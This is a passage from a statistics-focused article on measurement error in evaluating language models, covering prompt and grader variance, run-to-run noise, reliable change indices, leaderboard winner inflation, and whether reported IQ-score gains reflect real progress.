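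Some parts of a prompt also affect the answers more than others. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models that were playing assigned characters, and varied four parts of the prompt without changing its meaning. In most of the models, changing the task instructions or the option labels (such as A to E instead of 1 to 5) shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the item did. The researchers read the answer probabilities directly, so random sampling can't explain the shifts. If cognitive tests behave similarly, testing ten versions of the instructions would be more useful than testing ten versions of every question.

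All such components are uncertain when they rest on a handful of models or prompts. In Kishore's simulation, the estimate of how much the three models differed in severity was 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.14. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compared models across safety tests and across the software built around the models, had only five models left for this analysis. Its generalizability coefficient was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so the measurement could be anything from useless to good. Researchers can easily add prompts to narrow such intervals, but the number of leading models is limited.

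### When a language model does the marking

Researchers can score multiple-choice tests with an answer key, but they need a judge for answers to the Similarities subtest and the Alternate Uses Task. They increasingly use another language model as the judge, which makes the choice of that model a further source of variance.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a framework called *total evaluation error*, which applies generalizability theory to every choice in the evaluation process, including the items, the wording, the temperature, the grading model and the number of runs. Messing recommends varying all of these in a small pilot study, then calculating which change would reduce the error most.

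In one application, a safety benchmark, three grading models judged whether 141 answers from four other models crossed a safety line. Differences in the grading models' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance of the final average. Their disagreements about particular answers accounted for 17%, and differences in how the wording of the grading instructions affected their grades accounted for 12%. Differences between the answers accounted for 21%, and reruns for less than 0.5%.

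Such a benchmark usually uses one grading model, one prompt and one run. Messing projects that three grading models and three prompts would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three grading models and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the usual design and reduce the error by only about another 5%.

More test items can't compensate for a badly chosen grader. Messing shows this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Three grading models judged the same matches, and the target was their average over five prompts. Intervals based on one grading model and one prompt should have contained the target 95% of the time. The actual rate was reasonably close to that with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000, because the extra matches narrowed the intervals without moving their centre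 closer to the target.

The 44% shouldn't be applied to cognitive tests. Most of the safety answers were clearly harmless, and the graders disagreed about a small number of borderline cases. The manual for the Similarities subtest gives detailed marking rules, and the students who marked related verbal subtests by hand agreed closely. But a model's answer to the kite and airplane question may not resemble any of the manual's examples, and nobody seems to have published how much an IQ score would change if a different language model marked the test.

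Averaging over several graders also removes only the errors they don't share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils later learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error. Most of the models made similar mistakes, so their agreement wasn't evidence that they were right. Kishore built such a shared error into the simulated data by making all three models overrate long texts, and it didn't show up in any of the reliability coefficients.

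Messing also analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, without a grading model, and the results were very different. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance of the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 3%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts.

Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many of the answers to it were cut off before they reached one. If those answers had been counted as wrong, the share due to wording would have risen from under 3% to 70%. So estimates of wording error depend heavily on which prompts a researcher accepts as equivalent, as in *Brittlebench* with its typos and quotation marks.

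### Prediction noise and data noise

For tests with right and wrong answers, a simpler division into two parts is often enough. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them *prediction noise*, which arises because a model answers the same question differently from run to run, and *data noise*, which arises because the test could have had other questions. If p is a model's chance of solving a particular question, then

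total variance = average of p × (1 − p) + variance of p across questions.

Prediction noise is the average of p × (1 − p), and data noise is the variance of p. This has the same form as the formula for wording error in *Brittlebench*, with runs in place of wordings.

A hypothetical test has 100 questions, half of them easy and half hard. A stronger model solves each easy question 90% of the time and each hard one 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. Its prediction noise is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7)/2, or 0.15 per question. Its chance of solving any question is 0.3 above or below that average, so its data noise is 0.3², or 0.09. A weaker model solves each easy question 80% of the time and each hard one 20% of the time, so its prediction noise is 0.16 and its data noise is also 0.09.

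The stronger model is ahead by exactly 10 percentage points on every question. If both models take the same 100 questions, a test that happens to contain more hard ones lowers both scores equally, so the data noise cancels when we compare them. The prediction noise doesn't cancel, because each model's random draws are independent of the other's, and the two models' amounts add up to 0.31. The table gives the resulting standard error of the lead.

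| | Each model gets different questions | Both get the same questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run each | 7.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Average of ten runs each | 4.6 points | 1.8 points |

Ten runs reduce the error by about a third when the questions differ and by more than two-thirds when they stay the same, because variation between runs is then the only source of error.

Real models don't match this closely, so some data noise always remains. Wang measured it by comparing a very large number of model pairs, question by question, on many benchmarks. On MATH500, where each model answered each of 500 mathematics problems about 1,000 times, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, it was about a sixth of that from prediction noise for two versions of a model that had started from the same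 point in training. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, comparing models on the same questions and averaging over runs together cut the standard error of a difference from 6 percentage points to between 1 and 2.

Wang's explanation is that today's models learn from similar data in similar ways, so two models of similar overall strength tend to do poorly on the same questions. The result also depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what a short program does, prediction noise was the larger part at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was the larger part at 0.2, but the total hardly changed. At the lower temperature, models nearly always or nearly never solved questions that they had sometimes solved at the higher one, so the uncertainty moved from the runs to the choice of questions.

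A comparison between a model and people falls between the two columns of the table. The people in the norm sample answered the same questions, so the norms account for any difficulty that models and people share. But a model and a person probably differ more in which questions are hard for them than two models do. For example, rare words were no harder for the models than common ones. So an IQ score should contain more data noise than the difference between two models' scores on the same test.

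### Why the studies disagree about reruns

Wang finds that averaging over runs can make a comparison several times more precise. Messing finds that reruns contribute almost nothing, and in *ReasonBENCH* the differences between whole runs made up about 1% of the variance. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) finds an effect in between. On 99 programming problems, unlimited reruns would have narrowed a score's confidence interval by 14% for the typical model and by 23% at most.

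The studies disagree mostly because they divide by different quantities. In the next table, the stronger model from the example has the same run noise in every row, and only the question about it changes. The variances are in squared percentage points for the 100-question test. The last row assumes a broad group of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| What the researcher wants to know | Variance from runs | Other variance | Share from runs |
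| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its ability on such questions, from one run | 15 | 9 (questions) | 63% |
| The same, from the average of ten runs | 1.5 | 9 (questions) | 14% |
| Its lead over the weaker model on the same questions | 31 (both models) | 0 | 100% |
| Its place in a broad group of models on these questions | 15 | 400 (models) | 4% |

Messing's figure of under 0.5% resembles the second row. It describes an average over 141 answers, several prompts, three grading models and eight runs, and this averaging cancels most of the run noise. Messing notes that run noise was large for individual answers. Haase and colleagues' 11% for originality is more like the last row, because differences between models and prompts make up most of the variance in the denominator. Wang's comparisons correspond to the third row.

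The programming study resembles the first row, but its percentages look smaller because they describe the width of an interval instead of a variance. A 14% narrower interval corresponds to 26% less variance, since √(1 − 0.26) is 0.86. By the same calculation, the 23% corresponds to 41%. The study leaves open whether its result would hold at higher temperatures. According to the study, ten runs of 99 problems should not be treated as 990 problems, because the repeated answers add no new problems. On its data, pooling the runs this way sometimes overstated and sometimes understated the uncertainty, by a factor of about two.

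Run noise also depends on the kind of item, because it comes only from items that a model solves some of the time. If two runs conflict on a share c of the items, the prediction noise is c/2. In the repeat tests described earlier, c was about 3% to 6% on the Chinese laboratory examination, where accuracy was around 90%. Runs therefore contributed 0.015 to 0.03 of a total variance of 0.09, or between a sixth and a third. On the adaptive vocabulary test NoVo, c was 42%. If each conflict was between a right and a wrong answer, runs contributed 0.21 out of a total of at most 0.25, or at least 84%. That figure rests on only 33 repeated items, but an adaptive test should benefit far more from reruns than an easy examination.

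The researcher also has to decide whether the choice of questions counts as error. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. If only the fixed set matters, the data noise is zero and enough reruns can make the score as precise as needed. Considering only the fixed set would be reasonable for a published driving theory test, which is Wang's example. It makes little sense for an IQ test, since nobody wants to know how well a model solves those 35 puzzles in particular.

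No published study seems to have varied runs, wordings and items together on an IQ test with human norms. A pilot with the ten wordings and three runs from the example would take only 30 administrations per model. If the researchers kept every answer to every item, they could estimate the error from runs, wordings and items in IQ points and see which is largest.

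## When a difference between two scores exceeds measurement error

In April 2026, CryptoSlate reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 150 on the Mensa Norway test, up from o3's 136 a year earlier, and wrote that a jump of this size "suggests acceleration rather than drift". Showing acceleration takes at least three scores, and this comparison has two. The 14-point difference is evidence of a rise only if it is larger than measurement error alone would often produce between two scores.

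### The error in a difference

Each score is a true score plus an error, so subtracting one from the other gives

observed difference = difference between true scores + (second error − first error).

If the two errors are independent, their variances add up. They add even though one error is subtracted from the other, because each error is as likely to be negative as positive. The *standard error of the difference* is therefore

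√(first standard error² + second standard error²).

If two scores have the same standard error and their errors are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2, or about 1.41, times as large. For example, if each score is typically off by 5 points, the difference between them is typically off by about 7.1 points.

Clinical psychologists need this formula to tell whether a patient has improved. In therapy research, Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed dividing the patient's change by its standard error:

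reliable change index = (second score − first score) / standard error of the difference.

If the true score has stayed the same and the errors follow a bell curve, the index falls between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of cases. Anything outside that range counts as a *reliable change*. In their example, a patient goes from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a retest reliability of 0.80. The standard error of one score is 7.5 × √0.20, or 3.35, and that of the difference is 4.74. The index is 15/4.74, or 3.16, so the patient has reliably changed. (An earlier version of the index, from 1984, had the formula wrong. According to the reference page *Reliable Change Index (RCI)*, two other psychologists pointed this out in 1986, and the original team agreed at once.)

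A change that falls short of the threshold may still be real. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, calls such a change "indeterminate", which is a better word than "unchanged". If a test is noisy enough, almost every real change would fall short of the threshold.

### Whether 150 is reliably higher than 136

Calculating the index requires a standard error for each score, and nobody has published one for either model. The usual substitute is an estimate that assumes the IQ scale's standard deviation of 15 and a reliability typical of human tests. The last column of the table is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference.

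| Assumed reliability | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 0.90 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| 0.80 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 18.6 |

The 14-point rise exceeds measurement error if the test's reliability is 0.90, but not if it is 0.80. The reliability has to be at least about 0.89. Some neuropsychologists use a more lenient cut-off of 1.645 instead of 1.96, but at a reliability of 0.80 that only lowers the threshold from 18.6 points to 15.6, which is still more than 14. Voronoi later listed o3 at 135 and another outlet had it at 133. Starting from those scores, the rise would be 15 or 17 points, which with the 1.96 cut-off also exceeds measurement error at 0.90 but not at 0.80.

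All of these reliabilities are assumptions. The 0.97 is the lower of the published figures for a full-scale WAIS-IV IQ, and it describes people taking a much longer and more varied test in a single sitting. Blampied stresses that a standard error is an estimate for a particular sample in a particular setting, not a fixed property of a test like its number of items. A figure from people may be too high or too low for a language model.

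If both scores have the same standard error, a 14-point rise is reliable when that error is below about 5 IQ points. By the earlier estimate, the choice of puzzles alone gave o3 a standard error of about 6 points. GPT-5.4 Pro's should be smaller because it got nearly everything right. The rise is therefore close to the threshold, and we shouldn't put much weight on whether a particular assumption makes it reliable.

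Both scores were averages of up to seven runs, as CryptoSlate noted for o3. Averaging helps, but only with the part of the error that differs between runs. Suppose 0.80 is the reliability of a single run, so that each run has an error variance of 45 squared IQ points. The threshold for two seven-run averages then depends on where those 45 come from:

| Share of the error variance that comes from runs | Smallest reliable difference after seven runs |
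| --- | --- |
| None | 18.6 |
| Half | 14.1 |
| All | 7.0 |

If half the error comes from the choice of puzzles, the 14-point rise from 136 to 150 is a tenth of a point below the threshold. Seven hundred runs would lower the threshold only to about 13.2.

Even a large index wouldn't show why the score rose. If GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised some published answers, the change could be reliable without reflecting better reasoning.

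### Giving both models the same questions

The formula above assumes independent errors. But the two models took the same 35 puzzles, and as in the earlier example of two models, difficulty that they share cancels out of the difference. The general formula has a term for this *covariance*, the degree to which their errors move up and down together:

variance of the difference = first variance + second variance − 2 × covariance.

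A *paired comparison* takes advantage of this by comparing the models question by question. Questions that both models solve, or both fail, don't affect the difference. Only the ones they disagree on do. If the newer model alone solves b questions and the older one alone solves c, then on a test of n questions

standard error of the difference ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n).

Suppose an older model gets 70 of 100 questions right and a newer one gets 80. The standard error of this 10-point gap depends on how many questions both models get right.

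| How the right answers overlap | Only the newer model is right | Only the older model is right | Standard error | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No more than by chance | 24 | 14 | 6.1 | 11.9 |
| A good deal | 14 | 4 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| The newer model solves everything the older one does | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.9 |

The 10-point lead is reliable in every row except the first, which gives the same result as a comparison on two different sets of questions.

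Real models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Wang found that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is therefore about the same as that of a single score, whereas it would be 1.41 times as large if the two models' scores were independent. Comparing two models on the same HumanEval questions reduces the smallest reliable difference from 11 percentage points to 8, and also averaging over many answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

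The 14-point difference between the two IQ scores is about five puzzles. The evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro is better would be strongest if it solved everything o3 solved and five more. If the models were equally good at such puzzles, each of those five would have been equally likely to favor either model, and all five would favor the same model 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%, of the time. That just misses the usual 5% criterion. If GPT-5.4 Pro gained six puzzles and lost one, the chance of a split at least that lopsided would be 12.5%. Lott's website shows each model's answers to the public test, so anyone could count the actual gains and losses.

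The conclusion a paired comparison supports depends on which sources of error it accounts for. Wang gives the example of two models that never change their answers and get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right. The second model is better on those questions, and rerunning the models won't change that. But if their right answers are scattered at random, either score would typically move by 5 on another 100 questions, so the lead could easily reverse. A researcher who reruns both models and looks only at the spread between runs will become more certain of the lead on the original questions without learning whether it would hold on others.

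The standard errors in the table account for how much the scores would vary with other questions, provided the test is roughly a random sample of the questions we care about. They don't cover other kinds of question, so the newer model could be reliably ahead on matrix puzzles and still be worse at vocabulary.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

In the comparisons so far, the two models were chosen before anyone saw their scores. Leaderboards and news stories instead report the highest of many scores. The top model ranks first partly because it is good and partly because of luck.

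Suppose ten models all have a true score of 120, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5. Each model's score is an unbiased estimate of 120. The highest of the ten nevertheless averages 127.7, because the highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average. The excess grows with the number of models:

| Equally able models | Average excess of the highest score |
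| --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 12.5 |

The arithmetic applied earlier to the best of ten runs by one model also makes the reliable change index misleading when a reader compares the top and bottom of a list. With a standard error of 5, two scores need to differ by 13.9 points to count as reliably different, but the gap between the best and worst of ten identical models averages 15.4 points. Applying the index to those two scores will usually show a "reliable" difference where there is none.

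The effect is smaller when the models all answer the same questions. If half of the error variance is common to all ten models, for instance because the test contains more easy puzzles than usual, that half raises or lowers every score equally and doesn't affect which model scores highest. The excess then falls from 7.7 to 5.4 points.

Companies can also do the selecting themselves before a score is public. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test many variants of a model privately and publish only the one that did best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best would have come out two standard errors above its true score. They surely weren't equally good, and picking the best score also tends to pick a better variant, so the real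 inflation was probably smaller. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the same leaderboard.)

### What happens when the winner takes the test again

When the luckiest of the ten models takes the test again, its true score is still 120, but its new error is as likely to be negative as positive. Its expected score is therefore 120, and this drop of 7.7 points in an unchanged model is called *regression to the mean*.

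If the models really do differ, the winner falls only part of the way back. Jacobson and Truax give the standard formula for estimating a true score from an observed one:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average.

For a model that scores 150 in a group that averages 120, the formula gives 144 with a reliability of 0.80 and 147 with 0.90. For the ten identical models the reliability is zero, so the best estimate for each is the group average. The formula also raises scores that are below the average, so a model at the bottom of the list should do better next time. The average has to be that of the group the model came from, because using the human average of 100 for a list of leading AI models would lower their scores much too far.

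How far the winner's score falls on a retest also depends on whether the puzzles are the same. If they are, only the random variation between runs changes. Any advantage the model had because the puzzles suited it unusually well will remain until it is tested on new ones.

The later reports of 135 and 133 for o3 are lower than the first, as regression to the mean predicts for a model that made news by coming top, although three overlapping averages can't show that this was the cause. Both o3 and GPT-5.4 Pro were at the top of the list when they made the news, so both scores are probably somewhat inflated, and some of that inflation cancels in the difference between them.

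In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured how much picking the top-scoring model overstates its performance on 14 AI benchmarks. They split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, picked the top model on one half and then scored it on the other. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the winner's score was an average of 2.4 percentage points higher on the half used to pick it. The inflation would be smaller on a full benchmark, because halving the number of tasks multiplies it by about 1.4.

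To estimate the inflation on a full benchmark, they drew thousands of smaller random sets of its tasks, ranked the models on each set, and measured how much higher each set's winner scored on that set than on all the tasks. They then scaled the result to the benchmark's full size. This correction reduced the error in the split-half test from 2.4 points to 0.7. For SWE-bench Verified, which had 500 software repair tasks and 173 entries in early 2026, the estimated inflation was 0.9 points, so the leading score of 79.2% should have been about 78.3%. The largest correction, 3.9 points, was for a 50-task test of instruction following. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

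Xu and colleagues add that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and that seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. They recommend that anyone who claims a new record should lead by more than the estimated inflation. This is a sensible precaution, but the seven smaller rises may still reflect real improvements. Each previous record was inflated for the same reason, and both models did the same 500 tasks, so a paired comparison of each new record with the one before it would be the better test. The 0.9-point estimate also comes from the 2026 list, and fewer entries were competing when most of those records were set.

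### What a small gain can hide

A real difference between two total scores can also be a poor summary of what changed. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the reliable change index to single questions instead of whole tests. The study compared small open-weight models, Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 (both 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) with Qwen 3 (8 billion).

Every model answered the same 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The set had 500 questions each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 80,000 answers. A model's score on a question was the share of its ten answers that were right. Cacioli treated each question like a patient, with the old version's score as the score before therapy and the new version's score as the score after it.

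| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Net gain | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Questions with reliable improvement | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions with reliable deterioration | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Questions with no reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |
| Median shift among changed questions | 5 answers in 10 | 9 answers in 10 |

So each small gain was the net result of much larger gains and losses that nearly cancelled out. A total can stay steady between two runs for the same reason, even though individual answers change, but here much of the change reflects real differences between models. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but was reliably worse on about one question in eight.

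The losses weren't spread evenly. Llama 3.1 got worse on more physics questions than it improved on, and Qwen 3 did the same in law, but each gained in its other three subjects. Regression to the mean can affect subjects differently, because a subject in which the older version did well has more questions that can only get worse. Cacioli therefore isn't quite right to rule it out as an explanation on the grounds that it would affect every subject alike. The pattern still suggests that the overall gain is a poor guide to the change in any one subject.

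The paper also gives much higher rates of change, such as 86% for Qwen, for what it calls analysable questions. These exclude every question that both versions always got right or both always got wrong. The percentages for all 2,000 questions are fairer, because leaving out the clearest cases of no change makes change look more common.

### How far to trust the question-level counts

The index was designed for a person's total score on a test with many items, and it works poorly for a single question. Cacioli used one standard error for all 2,000 questions in a pair. Most questions were so easy or so hard for these models that the ten answers never varied, which kept the average error low. By the paper's figures, a question's score had to change by 0.17 for Llama and 0.11 for Qwen, so a change in two of the ten answers was enough for either model.

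A threshold of two answers in ten is far too low for a question of middling difficulty. If both versions have a 50% chance of getting a question right, their scores will differ by at least two answers in ten about half the time, not 5% of the time. A threshold of three answers would still give a false alarm in 26% of cases. Cacioli reports finding even more change with separate thresholds for easier and harder questions, and concludes that the single threshold was cautious, but it was not cautious for questions near 50%.

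The size of the changes is better evidence of a real difference than their number. If a model had a 50% chance of giving a particular answer in both versions, a shift of five answers or more would occur about 4% of the time, and a shift of nine almost never. Half of the changed Llama questions shifted by at least five answers and half of the changed Qwen questions by at least nine, so a good part of the change must be real.

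Cacioli also ran a permutation check, which shuffles the labels "old version" and "new version" 1,000 times to see what counts chance could produce. For Llama, the upper limit for chance was 229 questions, and both the 321 improvements and the 270 deteriorations exceeded it. For Qwen, the limit was 299, which the 306 improvements exceeded but the 254 deteriorations did not.

This check is weaker than it looks. The limits of 229 and 299 are almost exactly what you would get by tossing a coin to label each changed question (426 for Llama and 560 for Qwen) an improvement or a deterioration. If the shuffling worked this way, the check can show that improvements outnumber deteriorations, but not that more questions changed than noise would produce. The Llama counts are also inconsistent, because 321 and 270 add up to 591 changed questions, whereas the percentages in the table above correspond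 to 220 and 206, or 426 in all. Both of those smaller counts are below the limit of 229, so neither would pass.

A more direct check would be to run the null test described earlier, by collecting another ten answers per question from the *same* version and counting how many questions "reliably change". That count should be subtracted from the totals.

### One answer per question instead of ten

Most published comparisons ask each question once. To see what this misses, Cacioli compared the ten-answer results for the Llama pair with single answers at temperature 0. The single answers flagged 329 questions as changed, of which 83, or 25%, had not reliably changed. They missed 179 of the 425 questions that had, or 42%. (The paper's abstract calls the 25% a share of the unchanged questions. As a share of those, it is about 5%.)

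Some of these disagreements don't mean that the single-answer result is wrong. If a model's chance of solving a question falls from 90% to 60%, its most likely answer is still the right one, so its answer at temperature 0 doesn't change. The two methods measure different true scores. The ten-answer counts also contain false alarms, so some of the 179 "missed" changes probably never happened. Even so, one answer can't distinguish a model that nearly always solves a question from one that solves it slightly more often than not. Cacioli advises collecting at least three answers per question and reporting how many questions changed in each direction, which would take little effort.

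We can't infer from two pairs of small models, compressed to run on a home computer's graphics card, how much today's leading models change from one release to the next. A reliable change between two versions also doesn't show that the developer's new training method was better. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested 30 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, saved one after another near the end of a single training run. The copies' scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, spanned 1.7 percentage points, slightly more than the gain from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tests and model sizes differ. But stopping training a little earlier or later could have given the released model a noticeably different score, and retesting that model more often would not reveal this.

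## Does measurement error undermine claims of rapid capability gains?

News stories about record IQ scores usually imply that AI is improving fast. Measurement error gives a sceptic an argument against that conclusion:

1. Language models' scores on tests made for people contain a lot of error.
2. The gains in these scores are no larger than the error, or nobody has reported the error.
3. The gains are therefore no evidence of progress.

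Many scores contain a lot of error. On Mensa Norway's 35 puzzles, the choice of puzzles alone gives a strong model's score a standard error of roughly 6 to 8 IQ points. Averages over hundreds of questions and several wordings contain much less error.

The statement about the gains is weaker, because it joins two different situations with an "or". A gain no larger than the error is a good reason for doubt. A missing error figure only means that readers don't know how large the error is. They can still work out how large it would have to be to explain the gain away. If two scores have independent errors of the same size, the difference between them counts as a reliable change when

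standard error of each score < difference / 2.77,

where 2.77 is 1.96 × √2. Here is the result for three differences on Tracking AI's tests:

| Comparison | Time between models | Difference | Reliable if each standard error is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, unpublished test | 1 month | 6 points | 2.2 points |
| o3 and GPT-5.4 Pro, public test | 11 months | 14 | 5.1 |
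| Best models of May 2024 and September 2025, public test | 16 months | 60 | 22 |

The lead in the first row could easily be measurement error. The last row comes from Jaš, who plotted the best score of each month and found a rise from about 80 to about 140. Jaš gives no margin of error, but the standard error would have to be at least 22 IQ points to make this rise unreliable. A model with a true score of 120 would then score below 98 or above 142 about a third of the time. Nothing in the repeat tests suggests errors that large. Measurement error can therefore explain the difference between two leading models released a month apart without explaining the change over a year or two.

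The same figures don't support Jaš's further claim that the gains are accelerating. Scores rose 60 points in 16 months, or 3.8 points a month, but roughly 20 points in the last six months, or 3.3 a month. Jaš also fitted straight lines to the scores, and a straight line can't show acceleration.

### Why a trend is firmer than a pair

Several models spread over time give better evidence than any two of them. Suppose ten models come out at even intervals over 24 months, their true scores rise by 20 points a year, and each observed score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher draws the straight line that best fits the ten scores. The standard error of its slope is

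standard deviation of the errors / √(sum of the squared distances of the release dates from their average).

The ten dates lie 0.11, 0.33, 0.56, 0.78 and 1 year on either side of their average. The squares of these distances add up to 4.07, whose square root is 2.02, so the standard error of the slope is 5/2.02, or about 2.5 points a year.

| What the researcher compares | Real gain | Standard error of the gain | Standard error per year |
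| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two neighbouring models | 4.4 points | 7.1 points | 32 points |
| The first and last models | 40 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| All ten, with a fitted line | 40 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Hardly any of the nine steps from one model to the next would count as a reliable change, but a sceptic who dismissed every new release for that reason would end up dismissing a rise of 40 points. Dismissing even a small gain is a mistake, because a gain below the threshold is still weak evidence of improvement, and nine weak pieces of evidence that point the same way can add up to strong evidence.

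Most of the precision comes from the long period over which the models were released. If the same ten models had come out within one year, the standard error of the slope would be 5 points a year. Models also scatter around any trend line because some are small and others are large, and this scatter adds to the 5-point measurement error in each score.

### Errors that a trend doesn't remove

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but models that take the same test share some errors. A shared error does not change the trend if it stays the same over time. For example, if a norm table makes every model's score 5 points too high, the slope of the trend is unaffected.

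A shared error that grows from older to newer models, however, biases the slope. Suppose the oldest of the ten models had memorised none of the answers, the newest gained 12 points from memorised answers, and the effect grew steadily in between. The slope would be 6 points a year too steep. Testing 40 models instead of ten would reduce the random error of the slope from 2.5 to 1.3 points a year, but it would not reduce this bias of 6 points a year.

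Testing models on unpublished questions is the best protection against memorised answers. On Tracking AI's unpublished test, Jaš found a rise from about 70 to about 125 over the same 16 months, a gain of 55 points compared with 60 on the public test. Memorised answers to the public puzzles can't explain a rise nearly as large on unpublished ones. Jaš suggests that contamination made the public scores climb faster, but with tests this short, a 5-point difference is too small to show this. If companies trained their newer models on many puzzles of this general kind, though, scores on both tests would rise by more than the models' general reasoning had improved.

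Luck also inflates the record score more as the number of models grows. If a field grows from ten equally able models to a hundred over two years, and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the expected top score rises from 7.7 to 12.5 points above the models' true score. The record would rise by 2.4 points a year with no gain in ability. This is worth correcting, but it is small next to a rise of 40 points a year.

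### A detective game with its errors reported

One study of fast progress, *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026), did publish its errors. It turned a detective board game into a reasoning test. Each of the 11 cases opens with a short story and two to five questions, such as how the victim died. The player then visits about 15 locations one at a time, reads the text at each, and answers all the questions again after every visit. GPT-4.1 marked each answer from 0 to 3. It agreed exactly with human markers 87% of the time, while the human markers agreed with one another 89% of the time. The overall score averages the final answers with the answers at every stage, so a player who solves the case early scores higher.

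The game's publisher doesn't distribute the cases online, since players can enjoy each one only once. Models are therefore unlikely to have memorised them. For comparison, five computer science students at University College London played the same cases and scored from 0.89 to 1.80.

| | Release date | Overall score | Estimated human percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.10 | 15 |
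| o1 | September 2024 | 1.66 | 77 |
| GPT-4.1 | Spring 2025 | 1.45 | 53 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.04 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.10 | 98 |
| Average of the five students | – | 1.43 | 50 |

Leelawat and Griffin say that models' scores rose from the lowest quarter of human scores to about the top 5% over nine months of 2025. They attribute roughly half of the rise to steady improvement from one release to the next, and half to the arrival of reasoning models.

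Measurement error doesn't explain GPT-5's gain of 1.00 over GPT-4o. Five complete runs each of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gave a standard deviation between runs of 0.08. The scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.89, so the choice of 37 questions adds 0.89/√37, or 0.15. Together these give a single-run score a standard error of √(0.08² + 0.15²), or 0.17, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 0.24. The gain is about four times that, and the ratio would be higher if the calculation allowed for both models answering the same questions.

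The nine-month timespan is more debatable. o1, which the study dates to September 2024, was already at the 77th percentile. Measured from o1 rather than from the models that answer directly, the gain to GPT-5 is 0.44, or 1.8 times the typical error of a difference. That is just short of the threshold for a reliable change, although a question-by-question comparison might well put it over. The estimate of how fast the best models improved in 2025 therefore depends heavily on the starting model.

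The human percentiles are much less certain than the scores. The 95% intervals in the table come from recalculating the percentiles many times with different random selections of runs, questions and students.

| What varies | GPT-5, estimated at 98 | GPT-4.1, estimated at 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs only | 96 to 98 | 45 to 61 |
| Questions only | 90 to 100 | 34 to 71 |
| Students only | 93 to 100 | 1 to 82 |
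| All three | 86 to 100 | 0 to 91 |

GPT-4.1's interval runs from the bottom of the scale to the 91st percentile, so its estimate of 53 doesn't show that the model equals the average person. The interval is that wide mostly because there were only five students. GPT-5's interval is narrower because it scored above all five of them. The paper's abstract puts GPT-5 in the top 5%, which is the best estimate rounded, and its conclusion says the top 14%, which is the lower end of the interval, so the two figures don't conflict.

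Even the best estimate, the 98th percentile, is somewhat too high. It comes from a bell curve with the students' average and spread, and ignores the error in both. The usual formula for predicting from such a small sample includes that error and gives about the 92nd percentile. The students may also have underperformed. Those who spent longer on the cases scored higher, and Leelawat and Griffin suspect that a bonus for the best player in each case discouraged the others from trying hard. These problems affect how GPT-5 compares with people, but not how it compares with GPT-4o.

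### Creativity tests without a clear gain

Haase, Hanel and Pokutta's spring 2025 study, *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave two creativity tests to 14 models and reported no evidence of improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months. All 14 models are now long out of date.

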